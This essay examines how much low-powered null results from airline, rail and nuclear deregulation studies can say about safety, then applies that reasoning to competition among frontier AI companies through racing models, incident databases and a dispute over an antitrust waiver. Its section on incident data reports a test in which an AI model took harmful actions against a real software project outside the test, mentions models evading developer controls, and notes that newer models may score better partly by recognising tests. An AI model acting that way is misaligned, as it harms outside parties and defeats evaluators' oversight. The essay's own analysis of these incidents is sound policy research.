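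| Britain: fatal collisions, derailments, overruns | 0.83 | 0.37 to 1.89 |
| Britain: fatal collisions with road vehicles | 0.64 | 0.39 to 1.05 |
| Japan: all train accidents | 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.95 |

The second and third intervals rule out a 25 per cent increase, but the first is compatible with a rise of almost 90 per cent. None of them shows that privatisation made no difference, because all three include large improvements.

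The abstract of Evans's OECD report says that the available results show "no evidence" of an adverse effect. A later chapter restates the finding as evidence that restructuring "did not have an adverse effect", which is too strong for fatal collisions and derailments.

Passing an equivalence test takes a lot of data. If the reform changed nothing, a study needs about 500 accidents to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 25 per cent increase, and about 2,700 for a 10 per cent increase.

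### A record without catastrophes

For disasters there is usually nothing to test, only a number of years in which none happened. If λ is the old risk per plant-year and the reform multiplied it by R, the probability of n quiet plant-years is exp(−λn) without the effect and exp(−Rλn) with it. The Bayes factor is

exp(−(R − 1)λn).

Suppose a reform either doubled a meltdown risk of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year or left it unchanged, and we initially give doubling a 50 per cent probability. After 1,000 plant-years without a meltdown, equivalent to 50 reactors running for 20 years, the odds of doubling are multiplied by exp(−0.1) = 0.90, and its probability falls to 47.5 per cent. Lowering it to 5 per cent would take about 29,000 plant-years without a meltdown, or almost 600 years for the same reactors. A single meltdown during the first 1,000 plant-years would instead raise the probability to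 64 per cent.

A record without disasters lowers belief in a large increase in risk more than belief in a small one. The same 1,000 plant-years cut a 50 per cent belief in a tenfold increase to 29 per cent. They would also cut a 50 per cent belief in a doubling to 27 per cent if the original risk had been 1 in 1,000. The size of the cut depends on how many extra disasters the hypothesis predicts for the period, and a doubling from 1 in 10,000 predicts only 0.1.

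Norwegian aviation shows how a period without passenger deaths can look like stronger evidence than it is. In *Safety Inspectorates and Safety Performance*, Elvik and Elvebakk (2016) studied what happened after Norway set up an aviation safety inspectorate in 2000. The inspectorate was not a market reform, though fierce competition between airlines began three years later. The earlier trend predicted 14.8 passenger deaths in 2000–2012, and there were none.

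If passengers died independently of one another, the chance of no deaths after 2000 would be less than one in two million, but a single crash can kill many people. If a typical fatal crash killed 15, the trend predicted about one crash, and the chance of having none was 37 per cent. Elvik and Elvebakk think it likely that passengers became safer. They point out that even a crash as bad as Norway's worst, which killed 55, would have left an average of 3.7 deaths a year after 2000, well below the figures for the 1970s and 1980s but above the 2.6 a year of the 1990s.

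Over the same thirteen years, scheduled and charter flights in Norway had 32 accidents, all non-fatal, about two and a half times the predicted 12.9. The prediction may be too low, because it assumed that the accident rate would keep falling by almost 10 per cent a year from an already low level. Still, the excess is statistically significant, and a researcher who reported only the deaths would have misled readers.

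### Does pooling the studies help?

Studies that are too small on their own can be combined in a meta-analysis, which averages their estimates and gives more weight to the precise ones. If ten studies each have 20 per cent power to detect the same effect, and their errors are independent, the pooled estimate has 94 per cent power. A null result from the pooled estimate then lowers a 50 per cent belief in harm to 6 per cent. Pooling the estimates is better than counting null results, since multiplying the Bayes factors of ten separate nulls would lower the belief only to 15 per cent.

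Independence does all the work here. If the errors of k equally precise studies have a correlation of ρ with one another, the studies are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten studies are worth 1.2, and the pooled null leaves the belief at 45 per cent.

In the main meta-analysis of transport deregulation, published in 2006, Elvik found no sign that airline deregulation had affected safety, no significant change in road safety, and an improvement in rail safety. Elvik concluded that deregulation did not appear to have harmed transport safety, but added that it was still at an early stage in many countries.

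Of the 25 studies in the OECD report's sample, 11 concerned roads, ten aviation, two railways and two people switching between modes of transport. Eighteen came from the United States, including every airline study, so the airline estimate pools repeated analyses of one reform. According to McKenzie's Cato Institute article, McKenzie and Shughart examined deaths per passenger-mile on major airlines in 1964–86 and made "every effort" to find a harmful effect, without success. McKenzie took support from other researchers who had used different data series and techniques. But Rose's first analysis of the trend covered 1955–86, which includes all the years McKenzie and Shughart studied. Agreement between the two analyses shows that the result does not depend on the choice of method. It does little to rule out luck, because the crashes were largely the same, and nothing to separate the effect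 of deregulation from that of other national changes around 1978.

The railway estimate is based on one American and one British study, and Elvik called the improvement "a statistical association only". A third study, by Clarke and Loeb, also found fewer deaths after deregulation in American data for 1976–92. It covers the same reform as the American study in Elvik's pool, and its data begin when neglected track was at its worst. Deregulation was associated with fewer deaths even among trespassers, who gain little from better track, which suggests that the deregulation variable was partly measuring something else.

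Egan and colleagues' review of privatisation adds less than its breadth suggests. It began with 13,532 candidates and kept 11 studies, ten of them British and one Portuguese. For most of the industries it covered, it included only studies of employees' health. Its one railway study was an early version of Evans's, which Elvik had also included. Egan and colleagues said that much of the debate had taken place in "an empirical void". Their most robust finding was that stress-related illness increased among employees after a privatisation that cut jobs.

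Agreement *between* industries deserves more weight. British buses, American trucks and Japanese trains did not share crashes, so no single event could have biased all the results in the same direction. Null results from five independent reforms, each studied with 20 per cent power, would together cut a 50 per cent belief in a common harmful effect to 24 per cent. The agreement applies only to reforms that left safety regulation in place.

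### Catastrophes that nobody would survive to count

All of this assumes that someone would be alive to record the disaster, which might not be true for the very worst events. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore underestimate natural hazards that could have wiped out humanity, such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions.

In their simplest model, an eruption happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain people afterwards, the share with an eruption is

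PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this equals 1/11. They conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they say we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates of the probability of events that would certainly wipe out humanity. They therefore reject the well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

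Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the anthropic shadow argument leaves out half the evidence. Survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, as the model predicts. But a long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose Q is 0.1, and people look back on 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived. They compare two possible true rates, 1/2 and 1/11.

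- Surviving all 11 periods is 281 times as likely under the lower rate.
- Given that they survived, finding exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely under the higher rate.
- Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by 281/3.9, or 72 to 1.

A calculation that ignores survival and treats eruptions like coin flips also gives 72 to 1. The chance of surviving one eruption is 0.1 whatever the rate, so it cancels out of the comparison. The longer version of the model in Ćirković and colleagues has the same property, because its survival factor depends on how many disasters happened and how deadly they are, but not on how probable they were.

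Thomas also imagines a Martian, whose existence never depended on the Earth's volcanoes, studying the same record. The Martian would plainly use the observed frequency. A human with the same facts differs only in knowing "I am the human", and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

The same reasoning affects Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). They distrusted survival as evidence, so they used the Earth's late formation instead and found that events that destroy whole regions of space are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas's simpler method applies the rule of three, dividing 13.7 billion years without such an event by three to get a stronger bound of about 4.5 billion years.

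Thomas acknowledges that the reply depends on a contested assumption, which is that before seeing the record, a person should expect an eruption with its known chance, even though eruptions affect how many people will ever exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world imply otherwise, because under them, finding out which person you are is evidence for worlds with few people. Thomas thinks that we should be able to reason about chance in the ordinary way without first settling that dispute. This seems right, since otherwise an estimate of a coin's bias could depend on whether the flips affected the size of the population.

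For airlines, railways and reactors, the problem hardly arises, because even a meltdown leaves plenty of people to record it. The practical danger is ordinary survivorship bias. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who picks ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is not evidence about the diet, though it would have been if the researcher had picked the ten when they were young. In the same way, a study that looks back from the airlines operating today will miss any that went out of business after a crash, which it could avoid by following every airline from a fixed date.

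### Who has to prove what

Supporters of reform say that critics should produce evidence of harm, and critics say that anyone who changes a dangerous industry should prove that it stays safe. Studies with low power cannot settle this dispute, because they barely change anyone's beliefs. After a null result with 20 per cent power, someone who was 80 per cent sure of harm is still 77 per cent sure, and someone who was 20 per cent sure is at 17 per cent, so each can cite the study. With 95 per cent power, the first person would drop to 17 per cent and the second to 1 per cent, and it would matter much less who had the burden of proof.

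Critics are right that many of the null results are weak, but some still count as evidence. If ordinary accidents had doubled after American airline deregulation, the increase would have been hard to miss, even if the trend used for comparison was doubtful. Evans's data on common train accidents rule out increases much smaller than that, if the earlier trend is a fair guide to what would have happened otherwise.

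A critic who counts findings of harm as evidence must also let null results lower the belief in harm. Otherwise, the studies are not testing that belief. In the study with 20 per cent power, a significant result would raise a 50 per cent belief in harm to 80 per cent. Such a result has a one in eight chance of occurring, so a null result must lower the belief to 46 per cent for the average to stay at 50 per cent.

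A critic can still say that the harm is small, slow, or confined to disasters. Any of these may be true, but each is a narrower claim. A small effect on ordinary accidents is less worrying. An effect confined to disasters needs a mechanism, such as fewer spare parts or a neglected flood wall, and investigators can look for that directly.

The last possibility limits how much reassurance even a high-powered null result can give. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a reform increased common accidents. If it did, they think there is an 80 per cent chance that it also raised the risk of catastrophe, and if it did not, a 30 per cent chance. Overall, they then give a 55 per cent chance that the reform raised the risk of catastrophe. A null result from a test with 80 per cent power lowers their probability that common accidents increased to 17 per cent, but lowers their probability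 that the risk of catastrophe rose only to 39 per cent. If they saw no connection between the two, the null result would not change their belief about catastrophe.

### When the stakes are unequal

How strongly to believe in an effect and what to do about it are separate questions. A precaution is worth its cost if

probability of harm × loss prevented > cost.

Suppose a reform may have doubled a meltdown risk of 1 in 10,000 a year at each of 50 plants, and a meltdown would cost $100 billion. If it did, the expected loss rose by 50 × 0.0001 × $100 billion, or $500 million a year. Extra inspections that removed the added risk for $10 million a year would be worth buying if the probability that the reform doubled the risk were above 2 per cent. No null result in this literature would lower a 50 per cent belief in a doubled catastrophe risk to anywhere near 2 per cent.

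If reversing the reform meant losing all of the extra nuclear output, which Davis and Wolfram valued at $2.5 billion a year, it would not be worthwhile even for someone certain that the reform had doubled the risk of a meltdown. If a meltdown cost $1 trillion instead, the break-even belief would be 50 per cent. In that case, 1,000 plant-years without a meltdown would be enough to change the decision, because they lower the belief to 47.5 per cent.

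The size of the loss affects the threshold for acting, but it does not make the harm more probable, so critics would be wrong to treat a terrible outcome as likely because it is terrible. Supporters would also be wrong to treat a non-significant result as a reason to do nothing, because the 5 per cent convention reflects a judgement about stakes. It limits false alarms to one in twenty but sets no limit on missed effects. Raising the significance threshold to 20 per cent would increase a study's power from 20 to 44 per cent with the same accidents. A regulator who thinks a missed danger is far worse than an unnecessary inspection has good reason to accept the additional false alarms.

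## What the industry record can say about frontier AI

Regulators had to decide how far safety findings carry from one industry to another long before anyone worried about competition in AI. In the late 1990s, American states were opening their electricity markets, and nobody had yet seen how US nuclear plants would fare, so the NRC commissioned a study of industries that had already gone through a similar reform. *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (Bier, Joosten and colleagues, 2001) used US airlines, US railroads and British nuclear power to predict what might go wrong.

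They chose these three because they resembled American nuclear power and had usable data. They left out telecommunications, where safety is a secondary concern, and trucking, which is less centralised and less technically sophisticated. They reviewed published research and interviewed managers, unions and safety regulators, but did no statistical analysis of their own. The NRC had asked mainly about possible harm, so they produced a list of dangers to watch for, not an estimate of the overall effect.

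Airline and railroad safety records improved after deregulation, and competition made British nuclear managers pay closer attention to equipment reliability and to the regulator's rules. But Bier and colleagues found safety problems in all three industries, often after mergers, rapid staff cuts or a shift to contractors. British nuclear companies cut so many jobs that the regulator began to require a safety analysis before any major reorganisation. Companies and regulators had found the size and speed of the changes hard to manage. The environmental news service edie quoted Bier at the time as saying that problems arose "especially during a transitional period".

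A study that compares long-run averages can miss a dangerous transition. Suppose each sale of a nuclear plant raised its accident rate by 50 per cent for two years, then left it 10 per cent below the original rate for the next eight. The ten-year average would be only 2 per cent above the original rate, and researchers would report no effect. So the later studies of plant sales, which found no large increase in unsafe events, do not show that the warning was mistaken.

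Bier and colleagues also told the NRC not to count on the improvements seen elsewhere, because each industry had advantages that American nuclear plants might lack. Aircraft had been getting safer for decades, which may have hidden some harm caused by deregulation. The railroads' finances recovered while their safety regulator became more active, and British nuclear power received large subsidies after privatisation.

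### Conditions that frontier AI does not share

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The older records, despite their faults, were usable because the technology changed fairly slowly, exposure was measurable, and accidents were numerous and mostly contained. There was also a separate safety regulator, and owners bore much of the loss from accidents. As of late 2026, frontier AI meets none of these conditions fully.

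Airlines flew many of the same jets in 1985 as in 1975, so a crash in one year was evidence about the risk in another. AI companies replace their leading models within months. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a company's computing power doubles every six months, a sixteenfold increase in two years. One model's incident rate may therefore predict the next model's rate poorly, and comparing incident rates before and after a change in the market would also mean comparing two technologies.

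Researchers can measure airlines' exposure in departures, but for AI they would first have to decide where the danger comes from, and the economists who model it make different assumptions. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger comes only from developing a more capable system, so the danger ends when development stops. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), they assume that a system too capable for current safety methods stays dangerous until those methods catch up, even if development has paused. Gan divides the risk equally between these two sources.

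A comparison between companies could depend on whether incidents are counted per month or per unit of capability gained. Suppose one company takes a year to reach a given level of capability and another takes two years, and each has six serious incidents on the way. The faster company has twice as many incidents per month, but both have the same number per unit of capability gained.

AI systems make mistakes constantly, and most do little harm, so there are many small failures to study. But millions of people can use copies of the same model, so one flaw can cause thousands of failures at once. A thousand failures from five flaws are closer to five independent observations than to a thousand. No one knows whether everyday failures, such as invented facts, share causes with a loss of control over an AI system. Minor and fatal accidents can have different causes in other industries. In American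 mines, for example, hand tools caused a fifth of the minor injuries but hardly any deaths.

Governments kept safety regulation in place in all three of Bier's case studies, but regulation of frontier AI is much less developed. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models and report on them (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). In the United States, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. But Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, puts no limit on the speed of development and sets no penalties. By contrast, an airline that ignored the FAA could lose its right to fly. The AI companies also need not publish the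 audit results.

Limited liability would spare the owners of an AI company most of the loss from a catastrophe on the scale that people fear. If a company worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of harm, its owners would bear 5 per cent of it. Owners of nuclear plants also lost money whenever everyday faults stopped production. An AI company has a similar reason to fix faults that drive customers away, but much less reason to look for faults that customers never notice.

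### Models that start from an assumed risk

Because there have been no AI catastrophes to count, economists have mostly assumed a risk of catastrophe and calculated how competing companies would respond to it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) began this line of work. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each able to skimp on safety to finish sooner. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

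In Gan's more detailed model, each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. The period of danger runs from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that uses less computing power this way takes longer to reach the end of that period, which gives safety research more time to reduce the risk at each stage.

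Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, meaning the monthly risks added up over the whole period. If all the companies followed a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would keep slowing down as long as

V ≥ r,

where r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. A company that chooses for itself accepts another month only if

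V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of companies, κ is how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value. The first term is larger than r because a company that waits loses a full month of profit but removes only its own share of the risk, 1/N of the total. The second term is there because waiting also improves the odds that the company's rivals win the prize.

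Gan uses three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Under the common rule, companies then delay for another month only if doing so cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 per cent. A racing company delays only if the cut is at least 8.3 per cent, 33 times as much. Racing companies spend half of their computing power on research, finish in 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Under the common rule they would take 69 months and have a 6 per cent chance.

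The 75 per cent is an assumption that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on research, then chooses κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows what follows if AI companies are racing and the danger is high, but it is not evidence that either is true. The table gives Gan's results for the original assumption and for a lower one.

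| | Assumed risk of 75% | Assumed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Reduction in hazard for which a racing company would wait a month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Research share if a head start won nothing | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Part of the extra risk from racing that is due to the contest for the prize | 65% | 44% |

The last row averages two calculations, because the answer depends on whether Gan removes the contest before or after making each company count the full risk of its own research. Racing is more dangerous than a common rule in both columns. At 75 per cent this is mostly because of the prize, while at 25 per cent it is mostly because each company ignores the harm its speed does to the others.

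If the assumed risk is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ fits. At 10 per cent, a month of delay cuts the hazard by only 0.63 per cent, which is less than racing companies would require even without a prize, so they would spend more than half their computing power on research anyway. Gan reports median risks of 5 to 10 per cent from surveys of AI researchers. The researchers were not asked about development at full speed, which is presumably more dangerous, but anyone who took their medians as the risk at full speed could not use Gan's calibration.

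Even the direction of the result depends on the assumption that safety research progresses during a delay. If researchers learned nothing in that time, waiting would only prolong the period spent with dangerous systems. V would be negative, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Going from two companies to three multiplies the cumulative hazard by about 1.8. By the Poisson formula, a study would need about 90 catastrophes to detect an effect of that size.

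That answer also depends on the assumption that an extra company adds no risk if everyone's research share stays the same. If each company adds a fixed amount of risk, competitive pressure is greatest with three companies and weaker with four or five. But total risk still rose with every added company in the cases Gan calculated.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the assumed hazard decides whether companies race at all. Two companies choose how fast to advance while safety methods improve at a steady rate. If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour from which neither would gain by departing alone. At middling levels, both racing and holding back are equilibria, and at high levels only holding back is. The companies do better by holding back together than by racing together only if

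λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where λ is the yearly hazard from racing, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which each company's profits would grow if both raced.

Suppose racing would raise profits by 10 per cent a year and safety methods improve at half the companies' top speed. The threshold is then 5 per cent a year. A hazard of 4 per cent a year gives a one in three chance of disaster within ten years, and both companies would still prefer to race. They count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that holding back would be easier to sustain if they also counted the losses of others.

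*Racing to Ruin* suggests that a monopoly would not necessarily be more careful. When two companies can see immediately whether the other has stopped, they develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a second limit that Fudenberg and Koh calculate. The gap between the two limits depends on how a rival's progress affects a company's reward for its own progress. If the rival's progress lowers profits by the same proportion however advanced the company is, the limits are the same, and the two competitors stop where a monopolist would. The harm from competition comes when companies learn too late that a rival has stopped, or do not trust the rival to be rational.

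In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing firms that divide a fixed pool of resources, and find that more firms means more spending on speed and less on safety. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects its own success to leave it worse off, because a rival's disaster would harm it anyway. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but whether it makes the result more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated market.

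The models also disagree about specific policies. According to UChicago Harris, if one company credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's baseline, rivals do not respond to a small slowdown by one company. If that company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry gets only 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. Armstrong and colleagues found that danger grows when teams know more about each other, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. These findings can both be right, because teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once, while companies in Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to what they see.

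*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in the race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. This fits Bier and colleagues' observation that the link between poor finances and poor safety was strongest at small and unprofitable companies. But the researchers set the game's risks and rewards, and the finding concerns a player's position in the race, not the number of competitors.

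In most of the models, having more competitors makes a race more dangerous. But these models share a basic design, in which going faster helps a competitor win a prize and reduces safety, so their shared result is much weaker evidence than the same finding from several industries would be.

### What AI incident data measure

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, relies largely on press coverage. It has no measure of how much people use AI, so its counts cannot give a rate of incidents per use. If reported incidents rise by 50 per cent while use doubles, that rate has fallen by a quarter, before allowing for any change in how readily journalists report incidents.

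Journalists may report a chatbot's bad medical advice, but they will not learn that a model tried to evade its developer's controls in an internal test unless the company discloses it. The evasion attempt is much closer to the catastrophes that people fear. The databases are therefore a poor proxy for catastrophic risk, though they are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur.

AI companies could share their near misses with each other, as nuclear operators do through INPO. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Felstead found very few public details of how the exchange works. Outside researchers cannot see what is shared, so they cannot use it to calculate an incident rate.

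An incident in July 2026 produced more useful evidence. During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model took harmful actions against a real software project outside the test. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Its staff then replayed the scenario, which nobody can do with a plane crash. Because the testers know how many times they ran the scenario, they can calculate how often the model misbehaved. The institute itself reported the incident, and Anthropic published its own assessment.

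But the rate per replay applies only to one artificial scenario, with internet access on and some of the usual safeguards off. Nobody knows how often such a situation arises in ordinary use. Newer models attacked less often in the replays, but their output more often included remarks that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from better recognition of tests. The incident resembles a precursor because it shows one way things could go wrong. Like the vapour releases at BP's Texas City refinery, it can justify action without supporting any statistical comparison between companies.

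Outside evaluators gained much better access in autumn 2026. In September, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, would match a commitment on evaluators by Anthropic, which Amodei leads. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

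The evaluators are the most promising of these sources because they work inside a company, where they can learn about failures that never reach the press. They could also measure exposure, for instance by counting the hours AI agents work without supervision. But they will make the record harder to interpret, because they will find incidents that would previously have gone unrecorded, much as French nuclear plants reported more events under closer local scrutiny. If recorded incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI rise in 2027, better detection will be an obvious explanation. Both companies also chose to admit evaluators, and companies that refuse may differ from them in other ways.

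Even complete incident counts from every frontier company would not reveal the effect of market structure, because they would all come from one market, with no other to compare it to. Researchers could test whether companies that fall behind have more incidents, much as Rose compared airlines in good and bad years. But to test whether five competitors are more dangerous than two, they would need the number of competitors to change, and by then the models would have changed too.

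### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

In September 2026 Amodei called on companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman agreed that development needed to slow. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government for a waiver that would let the companies coordinate.

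Customers sued within days, and Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm people who pay for their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the four plaintiffs built their case from public statements. They quote Amodei, who had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, and Altman, who had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

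Felstead argued in 2025 for new legal protection for safety cooperation. The possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies from working together, even where a court would find nothing wrong. Felstead's examples of cooperation include testing each other's models, sharing reports of near misses, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. An agreement to pause raises the hardest legal questions because it restricts output.

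Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. Others have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Some lawyers think a waiver is unnecessary. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether current law already leaves rivals enough room to cooperate on safety or whether regulators should issue clearer guidance.

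The disagreement is partly about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can share a test for dangerous behaviour without slowing down, and INPO's record in the nuclear industry offers some support for this kind of exchange. The precedent is imperfect because AI companies compete for the same customers, whereas most utilities were regional monopolies when they set INPO up and gave up little by helping each other.

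The case for an agreement on speed rests on models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a waiver would be most useful at moderate levels of hazard, where both racing and restraint are stable and talks could help companies settle on restraint. If the hazard is low, each company would gain by breaking the agreement, and if it is high, companies would hold back without one. Gan's results also suggest that a short delay would achieve much less than a long one. If the common rule could delay completion by at most 12 months, the risk would fall from 75 to 47 per cent, whereas a longer delay could reduce it to 6 per cent.

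A waiver also would not stop a company from cheating. Gan notes that a company could still improve its odds of winning by advancing in secret while the others kept to the rule, so an agreement on speed would need some way to detect violations. Gan thinks the law should treat agreements on research limits and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but acknowledges that the model does not show that a waiver would be harmless.

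### What weak nulls leave open

Most studies of airlines and railways found no harm from deregulation, but they give only limited support to the case for letting AI companies compete freely. The Bayes factors of those null results show that many of the studies could easily have missed a moderate increase in serious accidents. The studies also examined competition under a safety regulator, in industries whose technology was improving for other reasons.

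Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that deregulation made airlines less safe. If it did, they put the chance that competition makes AI more dangerous at 60 per cent; if it did not, they put it at 40 per cent. Before seeing any study, they therefore think there is a 50 per cent chance that competition makes AI more dangerous. A null result from an airline study with 20 per cent power lowers that to 49 per cent. Even a null result from a study with 80 per cent power lowers it only to 43 per cent, because the two industries have little in common.

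The weakness of those studies does not support the case for fewer AI companies either. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that competition raises risk, lowers it or has no effect. After a null result from a study with 20 per cent power to detect an effect in either direction, the probabilities become 31 per cent for raising risk, 31 per cent for lowering it and 37 per cent for no effect. Harm from competition is still as likely as benefit. People who favour concentration would need evidence that concentrated industries are safer, and few of the studies measured concentration at all.

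The limited evidence on consolidation is mixed. US nuclear plants ran more reliably as ownership became concentrated, but they also began selling at market prices in the same years, which may explain some of the improvement. Bier and colleagues found that some mergers had caused serious safety problems, most notably the merger of the Union Pacific and Southern Pacific railroads. Poor labour relations, too few staff and insufficient planning seemed to make such problems worse. Two AI companies that merged to reduce racing could go through a similarly dangerous transition while their technology was changing much faster than a railroad's.
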